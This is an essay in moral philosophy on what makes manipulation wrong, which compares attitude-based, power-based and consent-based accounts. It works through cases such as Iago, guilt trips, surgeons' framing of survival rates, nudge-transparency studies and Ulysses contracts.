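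This looks like a manipulative guilt trip, but it is hard to classify as one on Noggle's 1996 account. That account asks us to judge Mike by whether he is moving Janice's emotions away from the ideals he accepts for her, and he thinks he is moving them closer. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that Noggle doesn't make clear whether the influencer's beliefs about what is ideal for the other person must rest on some effort to take her point of view. Werner argues that Noggle can't give a plausible and definite answer while remaining indifferent to whether those beliefs are valid.

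Mike's case shows the problem. If his sincerity is enough to clear him, self-righteous parents never count as guilt-tripping their children, which is hard to believe. If he must first have tried to see the trip as Janice sees it, we need to know how hard he had to try, and whether he still manipulated her if he tried and still thought she should feel terrible. If the test is whether the guilt really is excessive, the answer no longer depends only on Mike's state of mind.

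Werner criticizes Noggle, but a similar question arises for Klenk. Mike could say that his fear *is* a reason for Janice to stay at home, and that he chose his words to make her see it. Klenk must either take Mike's word for what counts as a reason or appeal to the reasons Janice really has. Baron may have a better answer, because she can say that Mike was reckless: he never asked whether keeping a grown woman from her holiday justified making her feel so guilty. That charge would be weaker if he had thought about it for weeks and concluded that it did.

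### Same act, different motive

We can test whether an attitude makes an act wrong by changing the attitude and keeping the act the same. Suppose the politician has a rival who gives the same speech and believes every word. Many people would think better of the rival, but this may be because they suspect that the insincere politician will forget the environment once she is in office, or because they object to her pretending to care. So suppose instead that she will certainly keep her promises, and that she admits from the start that she only wants to win before giving the same good arguments. Her attitude to the voters' reasons hasn't changed, but it is hard to see what they could still complain about.

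If Joan's sister gave equally lavish presents because she enjoyed giving them, and the relatives felt just as guilty, they would have some reason to resent Joan but none to resent her sister. This may be because people expect presents to express affection, so Joan's motive affects what she is giving them. Voters, by contrast, can assess an argument without knowing why someone offers it. Greenspan has suggested that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and the target, which would explain why a bad motive matters more in a family than at an election.

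We can also keep the motive and change the method. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine, and says she isn't manipulating its readers even if she doesn't care about their ends. Now suppose she and a colleague both care only about sales. She uses accurate information because it works best on her customers, and he uses exaggerated fears about the disease because that works best on his. Only his customers have a complaint, yet by Klenk's 2024 definition she is manipulating people too, because she chose the accurate poster to make money and not to reveal reasons.

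Klenk can accept that she is a manipulator and say that she does nothing wrong. He thinks manipulation is wrong when it breaks norms that require persuasion in a particular context, not by definition, and there may be no such norm against telling the truth to make money selling medicine. But then carelessness alone doesn't make an act wrong.

### Wrong acts and bad attitudes

A man who pulls a stranger out of a river only because he hopes for a reward has done the right thing for a poor reason. We may think less of him, but the stranger has no complaint about the rescue. Similarly, the marketer's attitude may reflect badly on her without making it wrong to put up the accurate poster.

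A person may also manipulate someone without deserving much blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that young children sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, and that manipulativeness is typical of some personality disorders. Age or illness may reduce the blame, but it would be odd to conclude that these people can't manipulate anyone. A four-year-old who sobs until her father cancels his evening out is careless about his reasons in Klenk's sense, but she is hardly at fault, since she doesn't yet understand what caring about them would mean.

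Someone who thinks the wrong lies in the attitude can reply that attitudes sometimes make acts wrong, and that Iago's failed attempt is the best example. But carelessness is objectionable only when it concerns something that matters, which is why nobody objects if a man is careless about whether his socks match. Carelessness about whether people see their reasons is therefore objectionable only if it matters that they see them. Klenk says it matters because manipulators fail to respect other people's capacity to respond to reasons, which is the Kantian explanation, and often leave them less able to govern their own affairs, which is the appeal to autonomy. His account therefore relies on these two explanations to show what is wrong with the manipulator's attitude.

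## Does the wrong lie in power over the target?

Iago's contempt for Othello's reasons would have done little damage if Othello hadn't trusted him. That trust lets Iago decide what Othello believes about his wife. Some philosophers think nobody should have this kind of power over another person, whatever their attitude toward that person and even if they never use it.

### Freedom and unused power

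The idea comes from the republican political tradition, which began in ancient Rome. For the Romans, a slave whose kind master left him alone was still unfree, since he could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) extends a metaphor of Isaiah Berlin's. Berlin thought a person chooses freely if every door in front of her is open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one whenever he liked. A person with such a doorkeeper lives under domination, meaning that someone else can interfere with her choices at will and she has no effective control over that power.

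A doorkeeper can interfere by removing an option, making it worse, or misrepresenting it. Pettit counts manipulating how someone understands an option as misrepresentation, so Iago interferes with Othello. The friend with the boxes interferes too, by making it worse to stay at home. Pettit's account also helps explain why the friend's disappointment differs from an offer of £200, which the possible-consent reading of Kant couldn't explain. Pettit points out that an offer people can reject only adds an option, so the money would leave a free Saturday as attractive as before.

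So trickery and pressure do have something in common. But robbers also attach penalties to options, and Berlin could condemn all of this as interference without mentioning anyone's power to close off options. Republicans differ in also objecting to power that nobody uses.

Suppose Helen believes whatever her husband, Paul, tells her about other people. He knows he could turn her against any of her friends with a few words, but he has never done so. Her autonomy seems undamaged, since she has chosen her friends by her own judgement. A republican would object that she keeps them only because Paul lets her. The objection would apply even if she never found out about his power. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without knowing it, although the person with the power must know that he has it.

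Someone who cares only about results could also worry about Paul, since he might use his power one day. That worry shrinks as Paul becomes less likely to interfere, but the objection to his power that Pettit (2026) raises in *Domination and Subordination* remains. Niko Kolodny thinks people should object to how others actually treat them, and especially to being ranked as inferiors, rather than to what might have happened in another possible world. Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world and differs from the mere possibility of a stranger acquiring such power.

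But almost everyone has some power of this kind. Carola's concern for Mark lets him control what she eats, and most people could mislead a close friend if they tried. In *Agency in Social Context*, Lawless (2017) argues that being open to other people's choices is part of what makes us agents. A chess player can't capture her opponent's knight unless the opponent also has the power to capture hers, and there would be no game if nobody could interfere with her moves. Similarly, a person can hardly have friends who have no power to hurt or mislead her.

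Republicans don't need to object to all such power. Pettit asks for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he thinks the prospect of losing other people's esteem is sometimes enough. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Marianna Capasso similarly argues that manipulation dominates people only when they have no control over it, for example because they can't easily detect or contest it. Helen would be safer if she had friends who told her when Paul was wrong. Such checks are harder to arrange against a government or an AI company that can influence millions of people at once.

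Even if Helen has no such protection, Paul hasn't done anything to her. Pettit accepts that there may be nobody to blame for domination, and he addresses the complaint to the state, which can change the laws that give some people power over others. His theory explains why Helen's position is bad, but it is hard to say that Paul has wronged her unless he sought his power or is trying to keep it.

### Injustice without a manipulator

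Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also starts from the target's position, asking what it is to be manipulated rather than what it is to manipulate. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect Desdemona, his behaviour would have been tragic, but nobody would call it manipulated. But Othello's beliefs would still have had the same faults if Iago had turned out to be a machine.

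The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like one Klenk takes from Enoch. A kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar with little except a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Injustice partly explains her love of the piano, but Klenk denies that this love is manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

Klenk then argues that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions, because some injustices don't depend on anyone's present intentions. For example, women once suffered sexual harassment without having the words to explain it, though no particular person was keeping the words from them. Technology makes some beliefs and actions more likely than others, and this too can be unjust. If people are entitled to the truth, and a recommender system leads someone to believe falsely that an election was rigged, then an injustice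 explains her belief. On Klenk's account she has a complaint even if nobody has the bad attitude that some other accounts require.

But the account covers too much. Klenk applies it to low bridges that keep some citizens from reaching a public beach. Those citizens have a serious complaint that the city has shut them out, but shutting people out is different from manipulating them. Injustice also explains why the victim of an armed robbery hands over her wallet, but the robber coerces her rather than manipulates her.

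Klenk's account also doesn't fully explain why manipulation is wrong. On his account, some wrong lies behind manipulated behaviour, but we need other theories to identify it. Klenk says Iago's injustice was negligence about Othello's reasons, which takes us back to Iago's attitude. In the case of the recommender system, the injustice is the violation of an entitlement to truth.

### The terms of a relationship

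Greenspan argues more specifically that when manipulation is objectionable, the manipulator sets unfair terms of social exchange, much as companies do when they fix prices. People constantly influence one another by showing what pleases and upsets them, and they generally accept this. But a manipulator takes more than his fair share of control over the other person's choice. He may also keep the terms unspoken, which makes them hard to dispute. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every tedious job as an alternative to some worse job he might have assigned. His staff may see what he is doing, but they still have to treat him as their benefactor.

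How much control is fair depends on the relationship, so the same tactic can be acceptable in one setting and wrong in another. Someone negotiating to buy a house might exaggerate his disappointment by wincing at a price he can easily afford. The seller expects this, probably set the price with it in mind, and can wince at his offer in return. On Greenspan's account, the seller has little to complain about unless the two had agreed to be frank. Klenk similarly denies that a bluffing chess player manipulates his opponent, because no norm of the game requires him to care whether his opponent sees his reasons.

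Now suppose the friend with the boxes sighs to seem more disappointed than he is. Friends treat each other's disappointment as a sign of how much something matters, and they give in partly for that reason. By exaggerating, he gets more from the woman's goodwill than he would have got honestly, and if she objects, he can say he never asked her to come. Yet friendship permits some manipulation. Greenspan thinks a friend may cheer up someone who is melancholy by quietly drawing his attention to the good things in his life, since this is part of a friend's role.

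A doctor who fakes the same disappointment to get a patient to take a drug seems worse than either. The patient has given her some authority, because he expects her to judge which treatments are suitable. He hasn't agreed to take drugs to please her, and since he depends on her for his care, he can't safely use the same tactic on her. Greenspan compares such abuses to a mutiny against Ulysses after his crew has tied him to the mast to keep him safe from the Sirens. The crew would be using a power that he gave them for another purpose.

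Greenspan's account is weaker where people have come to expect unfair treatment. If patients in some country expected doctors to steer them with sighs and frowns, the doctors would be keeping to the usual terms, but those terms might still be unfair. Greenspan recognises that an outside authority can assign roles within an unfair system. She therefore needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from custom, and her account doesn't provide one.

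### Manipulation by the weak

One of Pettit's examples of domination is the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora, and Pettit thinks that she would be unfree even if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted having the power. But Nora is the one who manipulates. She flatters Torvald, acts helpless, and rehearses a wild dance to keep him away from the letterbox. A letter there will reveal that she once forged a signature to borrow money for a journey that saved his life.

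If manipulation were wrong only because it dominates people, Nora's would seem innocent, since Torvald has the power. Greenspan comes close to this conclusion. She thinks a complaint about unfair terms loses its force if the terms were already unfair, and she calls manipulation that makes up for the earlier unfairness "compensatory". Her examples include subordinates who get a boss to accept an idea by hiding that it is theirs.

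But manipulation by someone in a low position can also be wrong, as when Iago manipulates Othello, his superior. Pettit can explain this case, because he holds that someone with little power in general may still dominate another person when an opportunity arises. Othello's trust gives Iago that opportunity. Greenspan also mentions the "tyranny of the weak", as when students manipulate a teacher into feeling responsible for their failure to cope with a course.

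Weakness can remove the wrong or only reduce the blame, depending on whom the weak person manipulates and what else he could have done. Suppose a prison warden hands over letters only when he feels like it, and a prisoner flatters him to get his own. It would be odd to say that the prisoner has an excuse, since that would imply he had wronged the warden. The warden has hardly any complaint, because he left the prisoner no honest way of getting what was his. Suppose the prisoner also plays on a nurse's sympathy until she smuggles in a phone. He is just as powerless here, but the nurse didn't make the rules and could lose her job. He has wronged her, though his desperation may partly excuse him. The four-year-old who sobs to keep her father at home also has an excuse. An older child who praises a violent father to keep him calm doesn't need an excuse.

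If Torvald would never have listened to a plain request from Nora, he can't reasonably complain that she flattered him. But if he would have listened, and she flattered him because it was easier, he seems to have a complaint, though perhaps a small one. His power over her is the same in both cases, so the balance of power can't be all that makes manipulation wrong. A republican could fairly add that domination taught Nora the habit of flattery. Greenspan notes that people who stoop to flattery may show too little respect for themselves, and a woman who has no reason to fear her husband has less need to flatter him.

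### One act between equals

The main objection to power-based explanations is that people can also wrong their equals. The woman and her friend with the boxes have roughly equal power. She could make him feel guilty next month, and either of them could end the friendship. Pettit's theory explains why Nora's position is bad, but the woman isn't in that position. She objects to what her friend did on one occasion.

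The friend perhaps had power over her only briefly, but Pettit allows that a mugger dominates his victim even though the mugger's advantage is temporary. Gädeke (2020) disagrees in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, arguing that this view rests on a misleading account of domination that considers only the interaction between the two people. The entry on domination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) describes a related dispute over whether having power can itself be domination or whether someone must use or abuse it. But even if Pettit is right about muggers, his theory hardly applies to the case of the boxes. He is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the freedom to change jobs. An awkward week is probably one of the relatively trivial penalties that he thinks people may not need protection against.

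Gorin takes a different approach in his chapter on gamification in Jongepier and Klenk's book. Gamification is the use of points and similar rewards to influence what people do outside games. For example, a social media platform that displays likes gives its users a reason to post whether or not they have anything worth saying. Gorin calls influence arbitrary if nothing reliably forces the influencer to track the other person's reasons. He argues that all manipulation is arbitrary in this sense and is therefore a kind of domination. He distinguishes this "interactive" domination, which consists in what one person does to another and can occur between equals, from structural domination, which requires no interaction.

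This fits the case, but it may only rename a familiar objection. Kantians already object to people who don't track others' reasons, and don't need to call it domination. Gorin also thinks that when some groups award coins to recovering alcoholics for staying sober, this is manipulative but typically permissible, so being arbitrary isn't enough to make an influence wrong all things considered. He says he doesn't yet know what to think about the moral significance of interactive domination, and he doubts that manipulation is wrong because it makes people less free.

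A more promising reply uses Greenspan's idea of a fair share. Between equals, each person decides how to spend her own Saturday, and the other may ask, argue or offer something in return. The friend takes a larger share of the woman's decision than she has given him, in a way that is awkward to challenge. He creates a small inequality between them rather than exploiting an existing one. Her ability to do the same to him next month doesn't excuse him, since two people who take turns overcharging each other both have grounds for complaint.

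The reply still assumes that asking and arguing leave the decision with the woman while a guilt trip takes part of it away. An account of power doesn't explain why, and the appeals to rational agency and autonomy were attempts to explain it. Power does help explain why the same act can be much worse in some relationships than in others. The woman can tell her friend the next day that he behaved badly, but a wife who depended on her husband for her home might not dare say the same to him.

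## Is manipulation still wrong when it helps the target or was requested?

Suppose Tonya has left her abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving tries to reason with her and fails, so he tells her that her friends will drop her if she returns, though he knows most of them would stand by her. She believes him and doesn't go back. A year later, she is safe and glad she stayed away.

This is a more serious version of everyday cases. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) describes one in which a father tries to get his son to bed by promising ice cream for breakfast, which he doesn't intend to serve. If good results and good intentions can ever excuse manipulation, they should excuse Irving.

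### What each explanation implies about Irving

Someone who cares only about results has the weakest case against Irving. An act consequentialist will approve of the lie unless an honest method would have worked at least as well. A rule consequentialist might also approve, because a rule that lets people lie only to friends who are about to return to a violent partner could do more good than harm. Sunstein worries that manipulators replace people's choices with those of outsiders who know less. This worry applies less to Irving, because he is backing a judgement that Tonya reached herself. But she may still know something he doesn't, such as that her partner has threatened to hurt her if she stays away.

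On the epistemic explanation, Irving wronged Tonya by giving her a false belief about her friends, whom she is going to need. An abusive man might also want her to believe this, since a woman who thinks her friends are ready to drop her has fewer places to go. If he taught her to doubt her own judgement, she has a special reason to want the truth from everyone else. This objection would not apply if Irving had nagged her every evening instead of deceiving her.

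Kantians also object, though not all for the same reason. On the possible-consent reading, Tonya had no opportunity to agree to the plan, because it would have failed if she had known about it. Kleingeld's reading is harder to apply because it concerns people who use others for their own ends, and it isn't obvious that Irving is using Tonya. Renzo can say that she did what she had reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

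Irving's attitude seems much better than Iago's, and better than Tom Sawyer's too. Greenspan offers Tom's trick as an example of manipulation that might be considered benign. Tom gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to enjoy it, and they even pay him for the chance. They come to no harm, but Tom wasn't thinking of them, whereas Irving was thinking of Tonya. On Baron's view, Irving might have shown the opposite vice if he had shrugged and said that it was her decision. Klenk would still call him manipulative, because he chose the story to keep her away rather than to show her why she should stay away.

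The effects on power count both for and against what Irving did. He helped Tonya escape a man who dominated her, but she now thinks she has few friends apart from Irving, which gives him more power over her than before. A republican would want to know whether she has anyone else to turn to if he misuses that power.

### A short-term loss and a long-term gain

Tonya has more control over her life because Irving lied to her. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy could therefore conclude that he did nothing wrong. But then it is hard to see why an honest method would have been better, as many people think.

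The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better reply. The lie reduced Tonya's autonomy for a while, because she made an important decision based on a story Irving had invented. That loss counts against the lie and explains why an honest method would have been preferable. But the lie increased her autonomy overall, so he was right to tell it.

This explains both common reactions to the case. It also gives a sensible answer when there is no short-term loss. Suppose Tonya weakens whenever she hears a song she and her partner used to dance to, and Irving quietly changes the radio station. She decides on the same grounds as before, except for one that she herself considers a distraction. Few people would think he owes her an apology.

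Appealing to long-term gains in autonomy can justify too much manipulation. The encyclopedia also describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own values. She loses a little autonomy at first but gains much more over her life. If only the total amount of autonomy mattered, teachers could manipulate students into almost any worthwhile course, and parents could do the same with their grown children's careers. Most people would be less comfortable with this than with what Irving did, even if the student gains as much as Tonya. The difference is presumably that Tonya had already decided to leave, whereas the student had not made a decision. But then Irving's defence depends on whose decision he was protecting, not on how much autonomy he produced. Some philosophers will reject this kind of trade-off altogether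 because they think it wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

Renzo doesn't think that protecting Tonya's own decision makes Irving's manipulation acceptable either. A helpful manipulator may care about his target's happiness, but he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her goal. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. In this case, the end is just that Tonya gets what she was trying to get.

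Tonya might well say that she decided to leave but never decided that Irving should hold her to it. People often make resolutions that they want to be free to drop. A man who resolves to walk to work, for example, hasn't authorised his wife to hide the car keys.

However, Irving's end can't be the problem by itself. A friend who goes over Tonya's reasons for leaving with her has the same end, but doesn't impose it, because Tonya can listen to her and still go back. "Imposing" must therefore refer to how Irving pursues his end, which returns us to Renzo's claim that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. That claim is plausible when Irving lies, but not when he changes the radio station. Renzo has a good answer to anyone who thinks kindness is a complete defence, but it depends on his account of the method, not on the idea of an imposed end.

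Irving's scruples may leave Tonya open to manipulation by her partner, who is sending flowers and promising to change. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argues that manipulation is unavoidable, and that when well-meaning people hold back out of a misplaced respect for autonomy, they leave us to be manipulated by people with worse intentions. He thinks we should be "more willing to manipulate for the good". He is right that holding back isn't neutral, but Irving could often respond by pointing out that the flowers are meant to manipulate Tonya. This would help her resist manipulation, whereas if he lies to her as well, her choice will depend on which man is the better manipulator.

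### The surgeon's choice of words

People often defend nudges on similar grounds, by arguing that some influence is unavoidable. Suppose a surgeon thinks her patient should have an operation that nine in ten patients survive. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when told that 90 per cent survive than when told that 10 per cent die, so she tells him the survival rate. What she says is true, and she wants what is best for him.

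Irving was protecting a decision that Tonya had already made, but the surgeon may have no such decision to protect. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 60 would agree to the operation and 20 would refuse it whichever figure they heard, while the other 20 would agree only if they heard the survival rate. The surgeon's wording affects only this last group. Because their preference depends on the wording, she is neither overriding a settled preference nor carrying one out. She decides for them according to her own view of what is best, and they have the operation believing that they made the decision themselves.

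She could reply that she had to say something, and that even if she gave both figures she would have to give one of them first. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out this defence roughly as follows:

1. A nudge influences people's choices only in ways of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. If an intervention influences people's choices only in ways of that kind, it doesn't wrong them.
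3. So a nudge doesn't wrong them.

The passenger who deliberately bumps his rival off a crowded underground train is a counterexample to the second premise, since somebody was going to bump the rival anyway. A defender of nudges could save that premise by saying that a deliberate bump is a different kind of influence from an accidental one. But then the same is true of a deliberate choice of words, and the first premise is false.

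The example doesn't show that the surgeon is as bad as the passenger, who was trying to make his rival lose a job. If the passenger instead saw a friend about to miss her stop on the way to a hospital appointment, and bumped her out just before the door closed, she might thank him. But she might also ask why he didn't tell her it was her stop. The patient could ask a similar question if the surgeon had time to give him both figures and explain that people react to them differently.

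Douglas argues that if the defence excuses a university cafeteria for putting the healthiest food at eye level to encourage healthy eating, it also excuses the cafeteria for spraying the air with a safe drug that gives people a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Most people would find the spray more troubling. But customers' brain chemistry would influence their choices anyway, since salty food makes people thirsty and low blood sugar makes them hungry. The spray replaces one set of chemical influences with another, much as moving the food replaces one arrangement with another. The staff intend the spray to change what people choose, and it probably pushes them towards different food, but both are also true of moving the food.

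Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Douglas quotes, think the intention matters, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". A surgeon who knows about the framing effect can't choose her words by accident, but she can choose them for a reason other than the answer they will get. One test is what she would do if hearing the death rate made patients more likely to agree. If she would then quote the death rate, she is saying whatever gets the patient to agree. If she would still quote the survival rate because patients understand it better, she is influencing him without steering him.

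### Do nudges work when people know about them?

The surgeon could also tell her patient about the framing effect. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that people should be able to unmask a nudge if they want to, but he assumed that nudges "work best in the dark". If that assumption is right, an honest nudger would have to accept less effective nudges.

Researchers have tested this mainly with defaults, which are options that take effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68, on a scale where psychologists call 0.2 small. The effect varied a good deal, and in two studies the default backfired.

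*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that compared nudges with and without a message disclosing them. People followed the disclosed nudges slightly *more*, by 0.12 on the same scale, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.23. This advantage may not be real. Two corrections for the tendency to publish striking results reduced it to roughly zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared in the studies that included a group who received no nudge. Some of the messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which may have made them more obliging. The safest conclusion is that disclosing a default does little to weaken it. Disclosure also made no clear difference to people's attitudes, such as whether they felt the nudge threatened their freedom.

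These results provide little evidence about the surgeon. Of the 117 comparisons, 103 involved defaults, and most of the studies took place online with little at stake. The only two real-world comparisons concerned food and showed almost no difference. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the same kind of experiment, also finds conceptual and methodological problems that significantly limit the conclusions.

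What the nudger discloses also matters. *Ethical defaults* (2019) tested separate messages about the behaviour a default was meant to produce, the default's purpose, and how defaults work. A patient who knows only that the surgeon wants him to have the operation doesn't know that her wording may affect his answer. To allow for that effect, he needs to know how framing works.

Full disclosure answers only the complaint that a nudge is hidden. People also object to nagging, which isn't hidden. A disclosed default may keep working because people approve of it or because they can't be bothered to change it, and we can't tell which from how many comply. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* treats disclosure as only one of six features that matter to the ethics of a default, including how invasive it is and whether it is customised. A default that followed each person's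 stated wishes would answer more of the objections than a notice would.

Bruns and colleagues report that, in surveys, a solid majority of Europeans and Americans support nudges, and that open nudges have more support than covert ones. This should reassure a welfarist who fears that people will resent being nudged. But the majority can't consent on behalf of a patient who would hate to be steered, and some supporters may be thinking of what nudges will do for other people rather than for themselves.

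### Asking to be manipulated

A person's own request seems to count for much more. In another of Dunstan's examples, Sarah is trying to drink less. Her friend Percy buys her drinks anyway, and accuses her of ingratitude when she tries to decline. Suppose Sarah asks another friend, Nadia, to nag her whenever she orders a third glass. Nadia also pressures her, but only Percy seems to wrong her.

All of the explanations can account for this. Nadia nags only because Sarah has consented to it, which is what Kleingeld requires. She is helping Sarah live by her own values, and Sarah is in a good position to know what drink does to her. Sarah has no false beliefs about what Nadia is doing. Nadia cares about Sarah's reasons, and has only the power over her that Sarah chose to give. Renzo's objection to helpers doesn't apply either, because Sarah chose the method as well as the goal. Nadia's nagging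 works in the same way as anyone else's, so it seems simpler to say that Sarah's request removes the objection to it than to say, as some people may want to, that Nadia is no more manipulating Sarah than an alarm clock would be.

Sarah's request covers only the methods she asked for. If Nadia invents a colleague who died of liver failure, Sarah can fairly object that she asked for nagging, not lies. Trickery is harder to request than pressure, because Sarah can't approve a particular lie in advance and still fall for it. She could tell Nadia to use any lie that works, but that is consent to a policy, and on a strict reading of Kleingeld she would have to consent to the particular lie. That seems too strict, because people sensibly agree to let others fool them within limits. If someone says she would love a surprise party, it would be odd to tell her that her friends wronged her by throwing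 one.

Hypnosis goes further than nagging, at least as people usually imagine it, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia they wildly exaggerate its power. Suppose a smoker pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him, and it works. He stops smoking without weighing any reasons, so the hypnotist has bypassed his reason more completely than Iago bypassed Othello's. Yet hardly anyone would say she wronged him, which suggests that bypassing someone's reason isn't always wrong. The smoker used his reason when he booked the appointment, and he is losing a desire he would rather not have.

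A hypnotist's client can't check what she is doing during the session, so he depends on her to keep to what they agreed. If she slips in a suggestion that he should book ten more sessions, his consent doesn't cover it. And if she manipulated him into booking the first session, his consent may not count at all.

### Which self has authority?

Suppose that on Friday night Sarah orders a third glass, Nadia starts to nag, and Sarah tells her to stop. People can normally withdraw their consent at any time. A patient who agreed to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday. But Sarah asked for the nagging because she expected to change her mind in the bar, and the arrangement is useless if Nadia stops at the first complaint. Ulysses also expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, so he told his crew to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. Some psychiatric patients write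 similar instructions, known as Ulysses contracts, which ask doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time.

The crew had good reason to obey the earlier Ulysses. He had foreseen how the song would affect his judgement, the effect would soon pass, and afterwards he would agree with his order. Derek Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates, which he wants to give to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. His judgement is clear, but he no longer believes in giving the land away. He could tell his wife that he is the one who has to live with the decision, and that he knows more about life than he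 did when she made the promise.

Whether the earlier or the later self has authority depends largely on why the person changed her mind. Her friends have some reason to hold her to her earlier instructions if the cause is something she foresaw as a threat to her judgement, such as drink, but much less if she has found new reasons. Asking whether she is grateful afterwards doesn't help much, because manipulation can produce gratitude too. If a hypnotist makes a man loathe cigarettes, he will be glad to be rid of them, but if she had made him loathe his brother, he might be just as glad to be rid of his brother.

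Sarah can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance how to withdraw. She might tell Nadia to ignore any request to stop that she makes in a bar, but to stop for good if she asks over breakfast. Sarah then keeps control of the arrangement, though not at every moment. Nadia's method also matters. Sarah can walk away from nagging, so Nadia wrongs her only slightly if she nags for too long. If Nadia were lying to her, Sarah would find it much harder to make her stop.

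Suppose that Tonya had also left instructions, telling Irving on the day she moved out to do whatever it took to stop her from going back. His lie would then be easier to defend, but she may not have meant for him to turn her against her friends. He also couldn't assume that her wish to return was only a temptation, because she may have learned something new about her partner. He would first have to find out why she wanted to go back. If she had written a letter giving her reasons for leaving, he could try to persuade her by showing it to her instead of lying.

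### Manipulating oneself

People can also use these methods on themselves. Sarah might pressure herself not to drink by telling everyone at work that she has given it up, so that it would be embarrassing to order wine in front of them. A man who is always late might mildly trick himself by setting his watch ten minutes fast, though this works only when he forgets to subtract the ten minutes. Tricking oneself all at once is hard, because it requires believing something while knowing it to be false, but it is easier over a longer period. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God, but couldn't, to act as if they did, by taking holy water and having masses said. He said belief would follow. By then they might have forgotten that they had set out to acquire it.

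These people probably do not wrong themselves. If Sarah owed it to herself not to use this sort of pressure, she could release herself from the obligation, and presumably she does so by going ahead. Kant believed in duties to oneself, and a Kantian might object that Pascal's convert is operating his own reason like a machine. But if manipulation is wrong because it involves dominating another person or showing contempt for their reasons, then manipulating oneself is not wrong in that way.

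The explanations that appeal to knowledge and autonomy apply better here, because a person can lose either without anyone else's help. The convert believes in God because he wanted to, just as Ruth believed that Colin was a thief because Sam wanted her to. His belief is no more sensitive to the truth than hers was. That may be bad for him, but it would be strange for him to demand an apology. He might have something closer to a grievance if many years had passed. A man who had himself hypnotised at twenty into hating the idea of children might resent it at forty, much as he would resent a parent who had interfered in his life. Even so, most people would say that he had made a bad decision about his own life, not that somebody had wronged him.

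Other people may have a clearer complaint about self-manipulation. A man who talks himself into believing that his drinking is under control can badly harm his family. Tonya may also be manipulating herself. If she rereads only her partner's kind messages, and plays the old song to avoid thinking about why she left, then she has partly created her own wish to go back. That gives Irving a better reason to interfere with it, and he could begin by asking her to read the other messages.

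## Is manipulation always wrong to some degree?

Even people who think Irving was right to lie to Tonya may think he should have tried a letter in her own words first. This suggests that something counted against the lie, even though it was justified. But a footballer who feints has nothing to regret, so it isn't obvious that something counts against every act of manipulation.

### Five positions and an interrogator

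In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle imagines a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and is waiting for it to explode. An FBI interrogator manipulates her into revealing its location. Suppose he plays on her vanity until she boasts about where she hid it.

Someone who thinks manipulation is absolutely wrong believes that nothing can justify it, as Kant notoriously believed about lying. Few philosophers accept this view, which implies that the interrogator should have let the bomb go off rather than use manipulation.

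Someone who thinks manipulation is always pro tanto wrong can approve of flattering a terrorist to save thousands of lives. The lives saved outweigh the objection to manipulating him, and his evil intention may also help justify it, but the objection remains. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, the objection can disappear altogether, perhaps because a person who is about to kill thousands has no right to complain about flattery.

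Marcia Baron combines these two positions. She thinks there is always a presumption against manipulation, but that some situations remove it. Where the presumption remains, other considerations can still outweigh it. The footballer's feint and an actor's play on an audience's emotions are situations that remove the presumption. The interrogator's case fits better among those where the presumption remains and must be outweighed, since he is choosing the least bad way to prevent a great harm.

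Finally, manipulation may not be inherently wrong. Anyone who holds this view can still condemn what Iago did, but must give a reason other than that it was manipulation.

If a feint counts as manipulation, the positions compare as follows.

| Manipulation is... | May the interrogator manipulate her? | Should he prefer an honest method that works as well? | Does anything count against a feint? |
|---|---|---|---|
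| Absolutely wrong | No | Yes | Yes, decisively |
| Always pro tanto wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, a little |
| Presumptively wrong | Yes | No, if the presumption fails here | No |
| Presumptively wrong, and pro tanto wrong where the presumption holds (Baron) | Yes | Probably | No |
| Not inherently wrong | Yes | Only if the manipulation has some other fault | No |

Four of the five positions allow the interrogator to go ahead, so to choose between them, it is more useful to ask whether an honest method would have been better. Suppose he could instead show the terrorist a photograph of the school next to the bomb, and her conscience would make her talk just as quickly and surely. If he ought to choose the photograph, something was wrong with playing on her vanity, even if the lives at stake outweighed it. If it doesn't matter which he chooses, nothing was wrong with playing on her vanity.

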